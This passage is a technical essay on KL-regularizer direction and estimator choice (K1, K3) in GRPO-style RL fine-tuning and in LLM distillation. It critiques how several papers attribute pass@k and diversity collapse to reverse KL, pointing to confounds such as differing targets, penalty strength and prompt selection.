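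A sharp target can't cause such a fall, because with 0/1 rewards the tilted target has a higher success rate than the reference model on every problem the reference model solves only some of the time. Suppose the reference model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the target solves both more than 99% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.1%, average pass@1 rises from 10.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 61%. On the second problem, the policy has moved away from its target. If the problems were not in the training set, poor generalization could also explain the fall.

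### Check the gradient before comparing directions

A comparison of KL directions also depends on the code. In RLHF and related methods, the KL regularizer is an average over all possible responses, so the code has to estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, study two common estimators. With ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y), they are

K1 = −log ρ,

K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

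Both average to KL(π‖π_ref) over the policy's responses, because ρ averages to 1. Many developers prefer K3 because it varies less from sample to sample.

A KL estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response appears. Adding the estimator to the loss accounts for only the first change, while subtracting it from the reward accounts for only the second. For K1, the change in the estimate averages to zero, so subtracting K1 from the reward gives the right gradient, but adding it to the loss applies no penalty on average. K3 gives the wrong gradient either way.

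A three-response example shows how large the error can be. Let the reference model be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and suppose the policy has almost dropped C, at (0.5, 0.49, 0.01). Both estimators average to the correct KL of 0.181. The table shows how each implementation changes the logits, per unit of learning rate and penalty weight:

| Implementation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
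| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.10 | −0.09 | +0.19 |
| K3 in the reward | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

Using K3 in the reward pushes C down even further. K3 is 16 for C, so subtracting it from the reward discourages the response that the penalty should restore.

The usual GRPO implementation puts K3 in the loss, and so follows the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). This restores C six times as fast as the correct gradient does. For longer responses, it follows the gradient of the same divergence at each token, averaged over partial responses from the policy. A run whose developers report a reverse-KL regularizer may therefore have followed a forward-KL gradient.

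One simple check is to set the reward to zero and start from a policy away from the reference model. A correct penalty should bring the policy back. K1 in the loss and K3 in the reward both fail this check. K3 in the loss passes even though its average gradient is that of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref), because the two divergences have the same minimum. To catch that error, developers have to compare the code's average gradient with the exact one on a small model, as Shah and colleagues did with a two-parameter model of binary sequences.

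They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β they tried, and K1 in the loss was often unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable, but K1 in the reward did better. For Qwen at β = 0.05, it scored on average 6% higher in relative terms on math tests and 19% higher on science questions. It also had lower entropy, while K3 in the loss kept KL(π_ref‖π) lower. Both differences fit the labels, but the two implementations amount to different regularizers with different targets, so the result doesn't isolate how KL direction affects the fit to one target.

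*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* examines another part of the gradient that loss-side penalties omit. An early token changes which later tokens the policy is likely to generate, and so how large the later KL terms will be. The method adds the later tokens' log ratios to each token's update. In the paper's main large-model experiment on math problems, this gave higher pass@16 and higher entropy than the usual loss-side penalty. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy with the full reverse-KL gradient, so the nominal KL direction doesn't determine whether entropy rises or falls. The methods also differed in how they normalized rewards and in how strong the penalty was in practice.

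Normalization can remove β from the update. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every response in a group is correct and the code subtracts β times a KL estimate from each reward before normalizing, the rewards differ only in that KL term. Their standard deviation is then proportional to β, so dividing by it cancels β, and the penalty has the same strength at β = 0.001 as at β = 0.1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* avoids this by adding its correction after normalization.

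### One filtered target and many divergences

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) come closest, among the experiments here, to holding the target fixed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. The target was always the filtered model, and the samples came from the policy being trained. They varied only the divergence, using a parameter α that runs from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1.

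The table gives results on 200 test problems. The last column measures the variety of lemmas that the proofs use.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Lemma entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| α = 0 (forward KL) | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.999 (near reverse KL) | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
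| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |

Moving toward reverse KL raised single-attempt accuracy and reduced coverage and variety, as the labels predict. Between α = 0 and α = 0.999, pass@256 fell by 6.5 points, or 13 problems.

However, changing α also changes how heavily the objective penalizes incorrect answers. Kruszewski and colleagues split the divergence into a penalty for incorrect answers and a term for the proportions among correct ones. When the policy is nearly always correct, the penalty per unit of incorrect probability is 1/(1 − α), which is 1 at α = 0, 10 at α = 0.9 and 1,000 at α = 0.999. The corresponding number in the RLHF objective is 1/β. Training at α = 0.999 therefore resembles RLHF with β = 0.001, which does almost nothing to preserve the proportions among correct answers.

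The GRPO run at β = 0.1 suggests this matters. Its stated objective uses reverse KL, and the tilted target at β = 0.1 is almost the same as the filtered model on problems the base model can often solve. Yet the run's results are close to those of the forward-KL run on all three measures. Either the stronger penalty preserved diversity despite the reverse direction, or the code used K3 in the loss and the gradient wasn't that of reverse KL. Neither explanation supports a simple rule that reverse KL causes collapse.

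The forward-KL run also departed from exact forward KL. Its largest weights made training unstable, so Kruszewski and colleagues capped them at 10. At α = 0, the cap limits the update for any correct answer whose target probability is more than 11 times its current probability. Forward KL should raise the probabilities of these answers fastest. The cap has almost no effect near α = 1.

Every policy was also far from the target. The filtered model never fails on a problem the base model can solve, so its pass@1 would be at least 86.5%, while the best trained policy reached 72.2%. The runs lasted only about three passes through the data, and Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that either the training path or limited capacity could explain the differences.

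They propose raising α gradually during training to separate the two explanations. If the final policy is more diverse than one trained at a high α throughout, the training path matters. If the two have the same coverage, the best fit for the limited model probably dominates. The test would need long runs, because a policy that starts broad may still be broad when a short run ends.

### A regularizer on selected prompts

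Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the reverse-KL regularizer for declining pass@k and recommend "mass-covering" divergences instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Bird dataset to write database queries, then tested it on Bird, on another query dataset (Spider), and on six sets of math problems.

| Training | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Math, average pass@k |
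|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.35% |
| DAPO, no KL penalty | 69.0% | 76.7% | 52.63% |
| Reverse-KL regularizer | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.45% |
| Forward-KL regularizer | 71.6% | 85.7% | 60.98% |

The two regularizers performed almost equally on Bird, the training task. The forward-KL version did much better on the other tasks, so it mainly helped the model forget less of what it already knew. Retaining knowledge is different from covering the target for the training prompts.

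The experiment also changed much more than the KL direction. The reverse-KL run applied both the reward and the penalty to all 8,958 prompts, using the policy's own responses. The forward-KL run applied the reward only to the 6,710 harder prompts and the penalty only to the other 2,248, which the original model already solved in at least six of eight attempts. It computed that penalty on correct responses saved from the original model, so the penalty worked like further training on that model's successes. The two regularizers also have different targets.

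One of their comparisons shows how much the choice of prompts matters. Using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative to KL, in both runs, they compared this split with applying both the reward and the penalty to every prompt. Pass@16 rose from 72.4% to 76.6% on Bird and from 84.1% to 90.3% on Spider. Accuracy when the model always chose the most likely token fell from 62.8% to 57.4% on Bird.

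The reverse-KL baseline may not have used a reverse-KL gradient. Li and colleagues follow the standard GRPO implementation, which normally puts K3 in the loss. If theirs did, both runs followed forward-KL gradients at the token level, and the differences came from the prompts, the samples and the filtering. Shah and colleagues found that the correct reverse-KL gradient improved performance on unfamiliar tasks, which is also evidence against KL direction as the explanation for the forgetting.

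Li and colleagues also measured coverage more directly. They built a model that wrote queries in five styles, trained it further, and counted the styles in 32 samples per question. With the reverse-KL regularizer, most outputs used one style, while the forward-KL version kept more styles. All correct queries earn the same reward, so either regularizer's target keeps the reference model's proportions among them. The target therefore doesn't explain the collapse unless one style was much more accurate than the others. The collapse could instead come from the training path, limited capacity, or the differences in prompts and samples.

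In the math experiments, training with the nominally reverse-KL regularizer did not always reduce pass@k. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average across seven tests rose from 65.4% before training to 68.0% with the reverse-KL regularizer and 70.4% with the forward-KL one. For Llama, the average fell from 55.1% to 49.6% with reverse KL and 54.4% with forward KL. One could not predict this difference between models from the regularizer's direction alone.

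### A target proportional to reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also attribute collapse to reverse KL. Their method, DMPO, samples a group of responses, gives each a target probability proportional to its reward, and moves the policy toward those probabilities with an approximation of forward KL. They compare it with GRPO on hard optimization problems that have many valid solutions but few near-optimal ones. On a measure of solution quality, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO 40.1% for text problems, and DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO 38.4% for problems with images.

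DMPO and GRPO differ in their targets as well as in KL direction. *Beyond Mode Collapse* treats GRPO as fitting a zero-temperature target, which puts probability only on the highest-reward responses. For three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, DMPO's target assigns probabilities of 42%, 38% and 21%, while the zero-temperature target assigns all the probability to the first. Policies that matched these targets perfectly would therefore still differ greatly in diversity.

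DMPO's group target also covers only sampled responses. If the policy never produces a good solution, that solution never enters the target, so the method lacks the main protection people expect from forward KL. The higher quality scores support DMPO as a training method, but they don't measure how many good solutions the policy retained or separate the effect of KL direction from that of the target.

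### Distillation with matched samples

Distillation avoids some of these problems because the teacher is a known target, and its probability for every token is often available. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, separate two choices that many comparisons combine: which partial responses the student trains on, and which divergence compares the next-token probabilities there. Crossing the two choices gives four methods, but only two of them match a KL divergence between complete responses:

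| | Partial responses from the teacher | Partial responses from the student |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL at each token | Forward KL between responses | Neither |
| Reverse KL at each token | Neither | Reverse KL between responses |

A fair test of KL direction compares the two rows within one column, because comparing the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell also changes the training text. DistiLLM-2, one of the methods in the survey, uses forward KL on the teacher's responses and reverse KL on the student's. This may be a good design, but we can't learn the effect of KL direction from the separate effects of its two parts.

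The methods being compared should also receive the same amount of information from the teacher. Some reverse-KL methods score only the token that the student sampled. Song and Zheng explain that lowering the probability of a bad token then does little to directly raise the probability of a better token that the student almost never produces. Forward-KL methods often use the teacher's whole distribution, which includes that better token. A difference in results could therefore come from the missing information rather than the direction of the KL divergence.

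Zucchet and Linderman's distillation runs do compare the rows within each column. To test whether the difference in entropy came from the training path or from the students' limited capacity, one could extend those runs until both KLs stop falling and repeat them with larger students.
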